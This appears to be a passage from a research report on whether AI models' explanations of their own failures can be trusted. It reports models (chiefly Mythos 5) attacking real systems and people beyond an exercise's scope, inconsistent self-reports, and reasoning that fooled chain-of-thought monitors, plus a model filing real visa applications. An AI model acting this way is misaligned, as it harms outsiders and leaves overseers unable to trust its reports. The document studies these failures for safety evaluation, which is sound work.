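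AISI was more cautious about its own incident. In early August its researchers were not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The model's own statements pointed in both directions. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes it as concluding, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", while it carried on with the attack. (GitHub is a website where developers share code.)

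On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation. It now thinks Claude's reasoning leaned towards concluding that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this. It also says Claude's own statements were not enough to support the confident claims Anthropic had made about Claude's beliefs. Its new diagnosis is *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and *recklessness*, which means pressing on with a task even when this could do harm.

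The two explanations call for different fixes. If Claude made an honest mistake about where it was, disconnecting the tests from the internet solves most of the problem. If Claude explains away warning signs, the same thing could happen in other settings, and Anthropic would have to change how it trains the model.

If the July explanation is right that Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, then convincing it that the internet was real should have stopped the attack.

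### Four methods and their limits

Anthropic's researchers used four methods, and they give limits for each.

| Method | What the researchers did | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Compared Claude's chain of thought with its actions | Models don't write down everything they are thinking |
| Follow-up questions | Cut off the transcript at a chosen point, inserted a question and collected answers | The wording of the question changes the answers, which may also be biased |
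| Interpretability tools | Described activations with a natural-language autoencoder, and measured how closely they matched the average activation before a given word | The autoencoder can invent things, and the second tool gives only a score for each word |
| Resampling edited transcripts | Changed the evidence in the transcript, then ran the model from that point to see whether it acted differently | The edits and simulated replies don't fully match the original setting, and the model may simply continue earlier bad behaviour |

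Anthropic says it trusts the first two methods most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but even familiar kinds of evidence can be unreliable. The ranking is surprising after what happened in July, because both methods depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, while the other two don't rely on the model's word.

Follow-up questions were useful when the researchers varied the circumstances and compared the answers instead of trusting any single one. Model graders classified most of the output, and Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any individual rate. A grader that is too lenient in both conditions will distort the difference between the rates less than either rate itself.

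### Could Mythos 5 tell that the internet was real?

The researchers took the tool outputs Mythos 5 had received and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as real only 1% of the time. It described the evidence as part of a simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether it was real in the remaining 27%.

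Mythos 5 was therefore able to recognise the evidence, but the gap probably overstates its bias. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each output was real, but nobody asked the model this during its run. The copies also hadn't seen the instruction that there was no internet access. A model relying on that instruction has some reason to treat an ambiguous output as simulated.

Another of the four cases allows a fairer comparison, because the unreleased research model involved spent a long stretch of its run testing whether its internet was real. It classed 31% of the evidence from that stretch as real, while a separate copy classed 66% as real. The gap is smaller but still large. The model wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and it reached the same conclusion in 75% of the researchers' replays of that stretch.

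Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions also changed during the run in ways that the evidence doesn't easily explain. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that it might affect real systems. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400. It then jumped to about 40% after the second *compaction*, in which software replaces a long transcript with a summary so that the model can keep working, even though a summary contains no new evidence about the outside world. However, the first compaction came just before a fall.

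Mythos 5's answers also varied with the stated audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was going ahead. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and claimed to be certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when the researchers challenged it, it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1% or 2%.

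Contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of one belief, but the contradiction doesn't show which answer was honest or whether the model had a settled belief to report. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

### Would it have stopped if it had known?

To test the prediction, the researchers returned to action 67, where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. They edited the evidence it saw to make the internet look more real, for example by adding details of security certificates. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs. Evidence that the internet was fake also made no clear difference to its actions.

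This is the best evidence against the July explanation, because the researchers changed what the model said about its situation and its behaviour stayed the same. But it doesn't show that the model's beliefs were irrelevant, since a model that writes "this might be real" could still think it probably isn't.

The researchers then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line present, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original way of uploading the package, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. So the model would apparently stop if it was certain the host was real, but not if it only seriously suspected so, which fits recklessness better than an honest mistake. The line may also have worked partly by hinting at what the testers wanted, since network tools don't normally announce that a host is not a replica.

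Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued its attack partly because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a reminder into the transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the transcript, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder.

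Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", but the experiment can't rule out that models simply follow recent instructions better, whatever comes in between. The intervening turns also seem to come from the original run, which had no reminder. If so, the edited transcript made it look as though the model had already been ignoring the instruction. A useful control would put three turns of harmless work between the reminder and the decision.

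### What the interpretability tools added

Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 points in the transcript. At 44 of them (19%), the natural-language autoencoder's description included a signal that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt. The second tool found activations associated with words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% of positions in similar text.

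Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down. The 19% would be more informative if the researchers had compared it with the rate in the early part of the run, when Mythos 5 was working on machines that really were simulated. If the tool mentioned real systems just as often there, the 19% would be little evidence of hidden doubt.

The autoencoder also described some of Mythos 5's follow-up answers as rationalisation, using phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". A stable signal of this kind appeared in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%). Anthropic points out that such phrases may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated.

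The researchers did include a comparison for the research model. The signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on anyway. They found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But if that comparison used only the 15 remaining answers from the same question, they would have had a roughly even chance of finding no signal even if it were equally common in both groups.

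### The other models' accounts

Claude Opus 4.7 gave a different account of its attack, which held up better when investigators checked it. Its exercise involved a fictional company, but the model found a real one with almost the same name. It recognised that this company was real but reasoned that it must be part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise's network. In follow-up answers, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system.

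If this account is right, more evidence that the company is real should change the model's behavior little, while evidence that it lacks permission should change it a lot. The researchers found both effects. With the unedited transcript, Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the real site in about 69% of runs. Adding a registration record for a long-established business left the rate at about 67%. A notice on the site forbidding access cut it to about 23%, and in most of those remaining cases the model only read the site without altering anything. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

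These tests support the claim that Opus 4.7 acted as if it had permission. That doesn't excuse what it did, because it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of re-runs. When the researchers asked who had granted the permission, it conceded every time that it had none. The notice and the note also included instructions about what not to do, so they could have changed the model's behavior without changing its beliefs.

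The research model's case shows how a true explanation can still mislead. Late in its run, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. Realising that the company was real seems to have been necessary, because the model never stopped when the researchers replaced the name with a fictional one. But with the real name in place, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. The transcript recorded an unusually good outcome, so a developer who relied on it would have expected the model to stop far more reliably than it did.

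When the researchers suggested to this model that its reasoning had been biased, it at least partly agreed in every answer. Anthropic counts this in the model's favour, but the question already included the case for bias, so some of the agreement may have been sycophancy.

### The UK investigation

In October, AISI published its own study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They used software to summarise the transcript and replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas" for real people. They then applied up to 16 further edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. From each version, they either let the model continue in a simulation for up to 50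 turns or asked it direct questions.

With about four edits, Mythos 5's output more often than not included a statement that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet the model continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, so the model did not necessarily submit malicious code in each of these runs.

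Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Three of the six were other Claude models and two were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

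Anthropic's single line about a live host stopped Mythos 5's original plan, while AISI's 16 edits didn't. The incidents and definitions of an attack differed, but where the information appeared may also have mattered. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, just before the model acted. AISI put its edits in a summary that the model read once, at the start of a long run.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn in the 25 runs with all 16 edits. The longer the attack went on, the more often the model said the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the increase. Another model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed the tool results without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning and judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, were neutral in six and supported a link in one.

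This is a serious problem for the July explanation, which held that Claude attacked because it believed its targets were simulated. In this case, the model was already attacking, and it said more often that the target was simulated as the attack continued. The statement seems to be at least partly a result of the attack rather than its cause.

### Reasons that all pointed one way

When Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated, it gave reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid, then counted how often each appeared in the models' answers. These are some of Mythos 5's:

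| Reason for thinking the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contained a file of instructions for Claude | 90% | People who use Claude to write code keep such files too |
| The maintainer's profile mentioned AI coding tools | 83% | Many real developers mention them |
| The exercise must be solvable | 34% | This assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise |
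| A real exercise would never permit an attack on an outsider | 17% | This makes the same assumption |
| The date was 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |
| Independent sources agreed about dates and other data | 1% | A lack of inconsistencies is evidence against a simulation |

Several of these reasons sound sensible on their own, and a person reading the transcript quickly might accept them. Such reasoning can also mislead a model monitoring the run, because it presents a harmful action as harmless.

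Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than any other model tested, including some less capable ones, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All of its invalid justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers take this as evidence of *motivated reasoning*, in which the conclusion that would let the task continue influences how the model weighs the evidence.

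The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks, because the maintainer was a real person, so a bad argument could lead to the wrong answer only by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. Bad arguments for the right answer are easier to overlook. A better test would reverse the incentive by giving the model a task it could complete only if the person were real. If Mythos 5 then produced bad arguments that the person was real, motivated reasoning would be hard to deny. If it still insisted that the person was simulated, it may just tend to assume that it is in a simulation.

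Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to conclude that an environment is simulated whenever the evidence is unclear. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model's stated justification for reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour was that a website or application was simulated, which was true.

### Which explanation fits best?

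An honest mistake is now the least convincing explanation for Mythos 5's behavior. AISI found that, given the same edited summaries, the model when asked said the attack would harm real people, but continued the attack when nobody asked. An honest mistake doesn't account for that, and neither does a habit of assuming that tasks are simulated. Either could still have started the problem, since the instructions were wrong about internet access.

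Motivated reasoning explains the invalid arguments and the retreats under questioning, while momentum explains why the reminder's effect faded and the model's answers drifted as the attack went on. The two are hard to tell apart because a model pursuing a goal and a model continuing an established pattern will both produce reasons to continue. Momentum from recent turns can't fully explain the behavior, since the attack continued after AISI's compaction had replaced those turns with a summary, although a summary can also carry a plan forward.

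AISI also suggests that Mythos 5's safety training may have generalised unevenly, and work better when someone asks the model a direct question than when it is deep in a long, difficult task. This would explain why the model could give the right answer when questioned but do the wrong thing while working, and why most of the other models showed a similar gap. Because this explanation is about training, it is compatible with motivated reasoning and momentum, which concern what happens during a run. AISI lacks the information about training needed to test it.

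Anthropic has that information and still couldn't identify a single root cause. It did find that it had probably made the problem worse by leaving out some training environments meant to teach Mythos 5 to respect boundaries. It had left them out partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The researchers later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with more of these environments. On a scale where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy's median score fell from 6 to 2, while the released model scored 4. This shows that such training can reduce the problem, but it doesn't show what caused it.

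Across both investigations, instructions tended to change behaviour more reliably than facts did. Mythos 5 usually obeyed a fresh reminder about scope and a heading that forbade the attack, and Opus 4.7 always obeyed a direct note from its operator. Evidence that real people were at risk often changed what the models said but not what they did. A developer could use this result without knowing what the models believed.

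### What simulations can't settle

All the follow-up experiments took place in simulations, so a model's claim in them that its target was simulated was correct. In Anthropic's replication of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In 76% of those harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. It never took such an action while stating that both were real. This pattern would appear if these beliefs made the model willing to cause harm, but also if the model adopted whichever belief excused what it was about to do.

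Simulations can also make models look safer than they are. AISI ran 100 invented scenarios several times each and found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

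The two investigations agree on a great deal, but they aren't fully independent. The teams shared and discussed their findings, and both used Claude models to simulate the outside world and classify the results. An error by those models could have affected both studies.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, may provide a separate check. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts. METR does not appear to have published findings on any of these incidents yet. Its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), concerned a different document and was based solely on that document.

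## What standard should an explanation meet before it counts in a safety decision?

A developer whose assistant has leaked a discount code can take the assistant offline, cancel the code, warn the shop and save the attack message as a test for later versions, all before knowing why the attack worked. These decisions need only good evidence that it worked and a rough idea of how often. Reporting an incident doesn't require an explanation either. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and eventually filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. Anthropic could tell the government about this without first working out what had gone wrong in the model.

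Some repairs also work whatever the cause was. If a separate program applies the discount at checkout and the assistant never receives the code, no message can make the assistant reveal it. In the document case, the developer could require a person to approve every outgoing email. These repairs can be slow or inconvenient for users, but they are a good choice when the explanation is weak.

### Decisions that lean on the explanation

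Choosing a narrower fix depends on the cause. In the discount-code example, the attacker wrote that the attack worked because of the claim to be a manager, but a fix aimed only at that claim would leave most of the problem in place. The wasted work matters little compared with the risk that the developer will consider the problem solved and stop looking.

A false explanation does more damage when the developer uses it to decide which other attacks the fix will stop. The developer might record that the assistant now resists impersonation and stop testing a family of attacks. But a customer who asks for a table without impersonating anyone would still often get the code.

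Developers also use explanations to discount failures as artefacts of a test. Suppose the attacker reports that the assistant leaked the code only because a placeholder company name revealed the test. If that's true, the leak is weak evidence about how the assistant treats real customers, but if it's false, a developer who accepts the explanation discards a real warning. Anthropic's withdrawn July explanation carried this risk, and AISI now advises evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Some failures are artefacts, but the developer should check by removing the supposed artefact and rerunning the test.

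An argument that a system is safe to release can depend even more on an explanation. The developer might argue that the leak requires someone to pose as a manager, that the shop's login system prevents this, and that the assistant is therefore safe. If the attack works without posing as a manager, that conclusion is wrong even if the login system works perfectly.

### How much does a good test add?

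Some invented numbers show how much an explanation should change a developer's mind. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the manager claim was the main cause of the leak. An explainer names it 80% of the time when it was the main cause and 40% of the time when it wasn't, because impersonation is an obvious thing to blame. Once the explainer has named it, the probability is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.80}{0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.40} \approx 0.46$$

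The explanation is useful evidence, but it's more likely to be wrong than right. The assumed error rates are only slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8's in the CHIVE experiment with planted hints.

The developer then runs an experiment that the explanation would pass 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. If it passes, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.46 \times 0.90}{0.46 \times 0.90 + 0.54 \times 0.10} \approx 0.88$$

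If it fails, the probability drops to about 9%.

This calculation works only if the test is independent of the explanation. Asking another model to read the same transcript is a poor test, because whatever led the first model to the explanation will probably lead the second to accept it. If the second model accepts the explanation 90% of the time when it's true and 80% of the time when it's false, its agreement raises the probability that the explanation is true only from 46% to 49%. An experiment can have the same problem if the explainer chooses which cases to run or decides afterwards what counts as a pass.

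The test also has to match the assertion being tested. The manager claim contributed to the leak, so the explanation would pass a test of whether that claim had any effect. But a test of the *main* cause has to compare the manager claim with the table request, which contributed more.

Whether 88% is high enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the explanation is true, $G$ the gain from acting on it if it is true, and $L$ the loss from acting on it if it is false. Acting is worthwhile on average when

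$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{L}{G}$$

If an explanation is 46% likely to be true, acting on it is worthwhile only when the possible loss is smaller than the possible gain. At 88%, the loss can be up to about seven times as large as the gain. An 88% probability may be enough for a change that the developer can quickly reverse, but releasing a system because of a false explanation could do a hundred times as much harm as releasing it because of a true one would do good. The explanation would then have to be more than 99% likely to be true, and even a second independent test as good as the first would only raise the probability to about 98.6%. A release decision therefore shouldn't rest on one explanation when the developer can add safeguards that work even if the explanation is wrong.

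### A standard that rises with the stakes

The standard below combines findings from the experiments with attackers, explainers and interpretability tools. It is not an official rule, and which row each requirement belongs in is a matter of judgement. Each row adds to the ones above it.

| Use of the explanation | Added requirements |
|---|---|
| Deciding what to test next | A precise claim, at least one rival explanation, and the raw transcripts |
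| Choosing a fix that is easy to reverse | Measured effects of the named cause and its rivals, with intervals |
| Claiming that a fix covers similar attacks | Correct predictions about unseen cases, and a trial of the fix on new attacks |
| Discounting a failure, or arguing that a system is safe to release | The explainer's known error rate, and replication by someone other than the explanation's author |

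A precise claim names a change and its expected result, such as "removing only the manager claim will lower the leak rate by at least 10 points". Models may need help making such claims, since DeFA was much better at finding the faulty step than at identifying the kind of error.

Slater and colleagues' study of Petri shows most clearly why an explanation should be compared with rival explanations, because the most natural explanation there turned out to be mostly wrong. The rivals should include luck, a mistake by the judge, and at least one feature the explainer didn't mention, since checking only the causes it names can reward it for hiding others.

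Raw transcripts let other people find what a summary left out, such as the repeated training runs that Epoch AI found in the logs of its research tests. Anthropic published the transcript of Mythos 5's attack so that others could build on its analysis. When a transcript can't be published in full, it can still be shared in part or with fewer people. For the UK incident, Järviniemi and colleagues describe an agreement under which a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could study the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could see redacted versions.

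Transcripts can also mislead readers. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's chain of thought would have caught earlier incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A reviewer should therefore look at the actions and tool results without the model's reasoning before reading the model's explanation of them.

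Measured effects need confidence intervals, because chance can make an unimportant factor look important in a small experiment. They also need to be compared with the effect of a placebo edit, because a paraphrase that preserves meaning can change a model's answers almost as often as the edit being tested.

Writing down predictions about unseen cases in advance protects against explanations that fit only the attack they were written to explain. It also exposes confident claims that are wrong, as many from the trained Qwen models in the CHIVE study were.

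A fix also needs to be tested against new attacks, because success against familiar ones may not carry over, just as the probes that Kirch and colleagues trained often failed on unfamiliar jailbreak methods. The test should include many attacks. If none of 30 new attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. If none of 300 succeeds, that limit falls to about 1%. These limits assume that the test attacks resemble those the system will face, and an attacker who learns about the fix will look for ones that don't.

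The explainer's error rate has to include false alarms as well as missed causes. GPT-6 Astra nearly always found the planted flaw in the stroke models, but it also reported problems in most runs on models without one. No comparable figures appear to exist for models that explain attacks. To meet this requirement today, a developer would have to plant known causes in similar attacks, add some chance successes, and count how often the explainer got each kind right.

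Replication should involve a different judge and newly written edits as well as different people. AISI and Anthropic both relied on Claude models to investigate Mythos 5, so METR's planned review would be more independent if it used other tools.

### Safety cases and accident investigations

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power, railways and offshore oil already write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer has to set out each claim, so a reviewer can see which ones depend on an explanation. If the developer lists the claim that the leak requires a manager as a separate step, the reviewer can ask for the experiment that supports it.

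A safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested its claims. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A language model could make this problem worse by producing a tidy argument for whatever conclusion the developer expects.

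Air accident investigators offer a better model for handling testimony. They interview surviving pilots and check what the pilots remember against flight recorders, radar data and wreckage. International rules call for the investigating authority to run the investigation independently, and the standard report format separates the facts from the analysis. An attack report could likewise give the attempts, edits and success rates in one part and the explanation in another.

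Aviation regulators also separate stopping a danger from explaining it. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash, based on early signs that the two crashes were similar. The US regulator required a much better explanation and a tested repair before it let the plane fly again in November 2020. By then, Boeing had changed the flight-control software that had contributed to both crashes.

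Unlike aircraft accident investigators, who can't repeat a crash to see which factor mattered, AI developers can often rerun the target model many times with little effort. They therefore have less excuse for relying on model-written explanations, at least when the attack is short.

### What courts ask of experts and machines

US federal judges decide whether an expert's testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, they have considered whether anyone has tested the expert's method, what its error rate is, and whether other specialists have reviewed or accepted it. They may also ask whether the expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations. These questions overlap heavily with the standard above.

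The rules are less clear if nobody testifies as an expert. Suppose the shop sues the assistant's developer, and an engineer who doesn't know how the explainer works reads out its account of the leak. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) drafted a new Rule 707 for such evidence. A party offering an AI system's output would have to show that the output is based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. That would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances other proof of reliability could be enough.

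The committee's draft notes suggest asking whether someone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it. These questions would suit explanations of attacks well. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable, though validation studies that show a low error rate could make up for this. Under the notes, an explainer that nobody fully understands could therefore be acceptable if someone has measured its error rate and found it to be low.

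The draft isn't in force. The Advisory Committee decided in May 2026 to study it further with technology experts, and Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it sent the proposal back in June. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are moving towards shelving the project.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes another approach in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026): extending the hearsay rules to statements by AI. Bellin points out that no US rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, though the same statement from a person would generally be inadmissible as hearsay. Under Bellin's proposal, some AI statements would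 still be admissible under the hearsay exceptions.

The Advisory Committee considers hearsay rules a poor fit for machine output, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with a machine. A language model is a partial exception because it can answer questions. Investigators asked Mythos 5 thousands of follow-up questions, but its answers changed with the wording and the supposed audience. The questioning was good at exposing contradictions but much worse at establishing why the model had acted.

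A judge has to admit evidence or exclude it, while a developer can use a weak explanation to choose the next experiment without using it in a release decision. A method can also be reliable enough for a court and still be wrong about a particular attack.

### Do incident-reporting rules require a cause?

The European Union does ask for an explanation in its Code of Practice, which helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report on a serious incident should contain details including the chain of events, the available evidence and a *root cause analysis*. The analysis has to describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs. This covers which part of the input mattered, and "factors" is broad enough to cover reasoning or training.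 But the requirement doesn't specify how strong the evidence for the analysis must be.

The Code is also optional. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies can show compliance with the law in other ways, and that the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A separate duty to report serious incidents covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offered a draft template for those reports.

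A company that follows the Code could apply stricter standards to its own explanations. METR's (2025) example safety framework, based partly on the Code, includes scientific standards for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For an explanation of an attack, internal validity would mean that the named cause produced the measured effect, rather than something else that changed alongside it. External validity would mean that the finding holds for other attacks and settings. Reproducibility would mean that someone else could repeat the experiment and get a similar result.

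California asks for much less. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, created a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text of the law on CounselStack lists four things that a report must include:

- the date of the incident
- why it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
- whether it involved internal use of the model.

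None of these is a cause. Developers and members of the public can submit their reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so outsiders may not be able to check an explanation even if a company includes one. Cal OES's first yearly report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

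Some incidents never enter this system. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't cover the breach. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that OpenAI notified EU authorities, but that EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI says voluntary investigations of such incidents found concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited.

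*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a first step. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving the government some power to check their claims. The report argues that California should strengthen its capacity for assessment and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. For explanations, enough information would have to include the transcripts and failed experiments, because an official who receives only a company's conclusion cannot verify it.

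*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced proposals in November 2026 for wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. Two recently signed California laws could supply people to do the checking. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither the announced proposals nor the descriptions of these laws include a test for claims about why a model failed.

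Hoefer reports that a White House task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and that in October 2026 three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. No regulator or court in the EU or the United States appears to have adopted a standard specifically for explanations written by models. Until one does, a company could at least state in its incident reports which model wrote the explanation, what material the model was given, and which claims in the explanation somebody has tested.

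### Should an explanation be judged by its usefulness?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers focus too much on whether self-explanations are plausible or faithful. They want more attention to *actionability*, which is how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act effectively. They think a model's explanation is best treated as an argument for a person to evaluate. It can bring out assumptions, put technical findings into plain language, or add a perspective the person had missed.

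Early in an investigation, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to be useful. The developer could have several models each argue for a different cause of the leak, then use their arguments to plan experiments. Even a wrong explanation might lead the developer to test something important.

Herrewijnen and colleagues present actionability as an addition to faithfulness, not a replacement for it. They state that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so seeming helpful is not enough. They also consider self-explanations insufficient on their own for fully autonomous systems in high-stakes settings.

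They disagree with the standard proposed here mainly over testing, because they consider methods that edit the input unsuitable for judging self-explanations. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and deleting a comma can change its answer. It may also answer from stored knowledge after the relevant words are removed, or react to the unnatural wording of the edited text.

These are good reasons to distrust a single edit and a single run. Resampling accounts for random variation, placebo edits measure sensitivity to small changes, and natural rewriting makes the edited text less odd. Stored knowledge is less of a problem than it seems, because if the assistant leaks the code just as often without the manager claim, the claim wasn't necessary, whatever the assistant relied on instead. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that such a result can itself show that an explanation is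 unfaithful.

If developers gave up edit-based tests, they would need another way to tell which explanations are safe to act on. The position paper doesn't provide one, and it reports no experiments. Its most promising suggestion is to compare the decisions people make with and without an explanation. To apply this to attacks, researchers could give two groups of engineers the transcript, give only one group the explanation, and compare how well each group's fixes resist new attacks.

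That experiment would measure what matters most to a developer choosing a fix, but a false explanation could still do well in it. If official-looking documents tend to be long, an engineer who blames the official look might write a filter that also happens to catch long documents. The fix would work until an attacker sent a short one. An explanation used to support a claim about future attacks therefore has to be true as well as useful.

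### What if there isn't time?

Meeting the full standard could take weeks, and someone may be exploiting the weakness in the meantime. This objection is strongest for long agent runs. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so repeating one from the start dozens of times for each suspected cause would be slow and expensive. Restarting near the decision is faster and cheaper, but the cause may already be in the earlier part of the transcript, which the restart keeps.

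Anthropic says it limited the analysis behind its July explanation because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Its initial search of about 141,000 transcripts also missed a fourth incident, which the company found in August. Anthropic was right to report quickly what Claude had done, since the affected companies needed to know, but it was wrong to include a confident account of what Claude believed.

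Urgent decisions rarely need the full standard, because the developer can usually contain the problem without knowing the cause, for example by disconnecting a test from the internet or taking the discount code away from the assistant. If the service has to stay online, the developer can install a reversible fix and label the explanation provisional. For a short message, the developer can run basic tests soon afterwards, and CHIVE's low model fees suggest that these needn't be expensive.

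The EU Code's timetable already allows for explanations that improve over time. As the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, a company must first report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and then update the report every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. An early report could list the suspected causes and the tests still to run, and later ones could add the results.

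A provisional explanation may become permanent because nobody returns to it once the emergency has passed. To prevent this, the developer could give the temporary fix an expiry date and keep the attack on the list of open problems until someone has tested the explanation. In the discount-code case, the developer would keep testing the assistant with table requests from ordinary customers, even after the attacker's message had stopped working.
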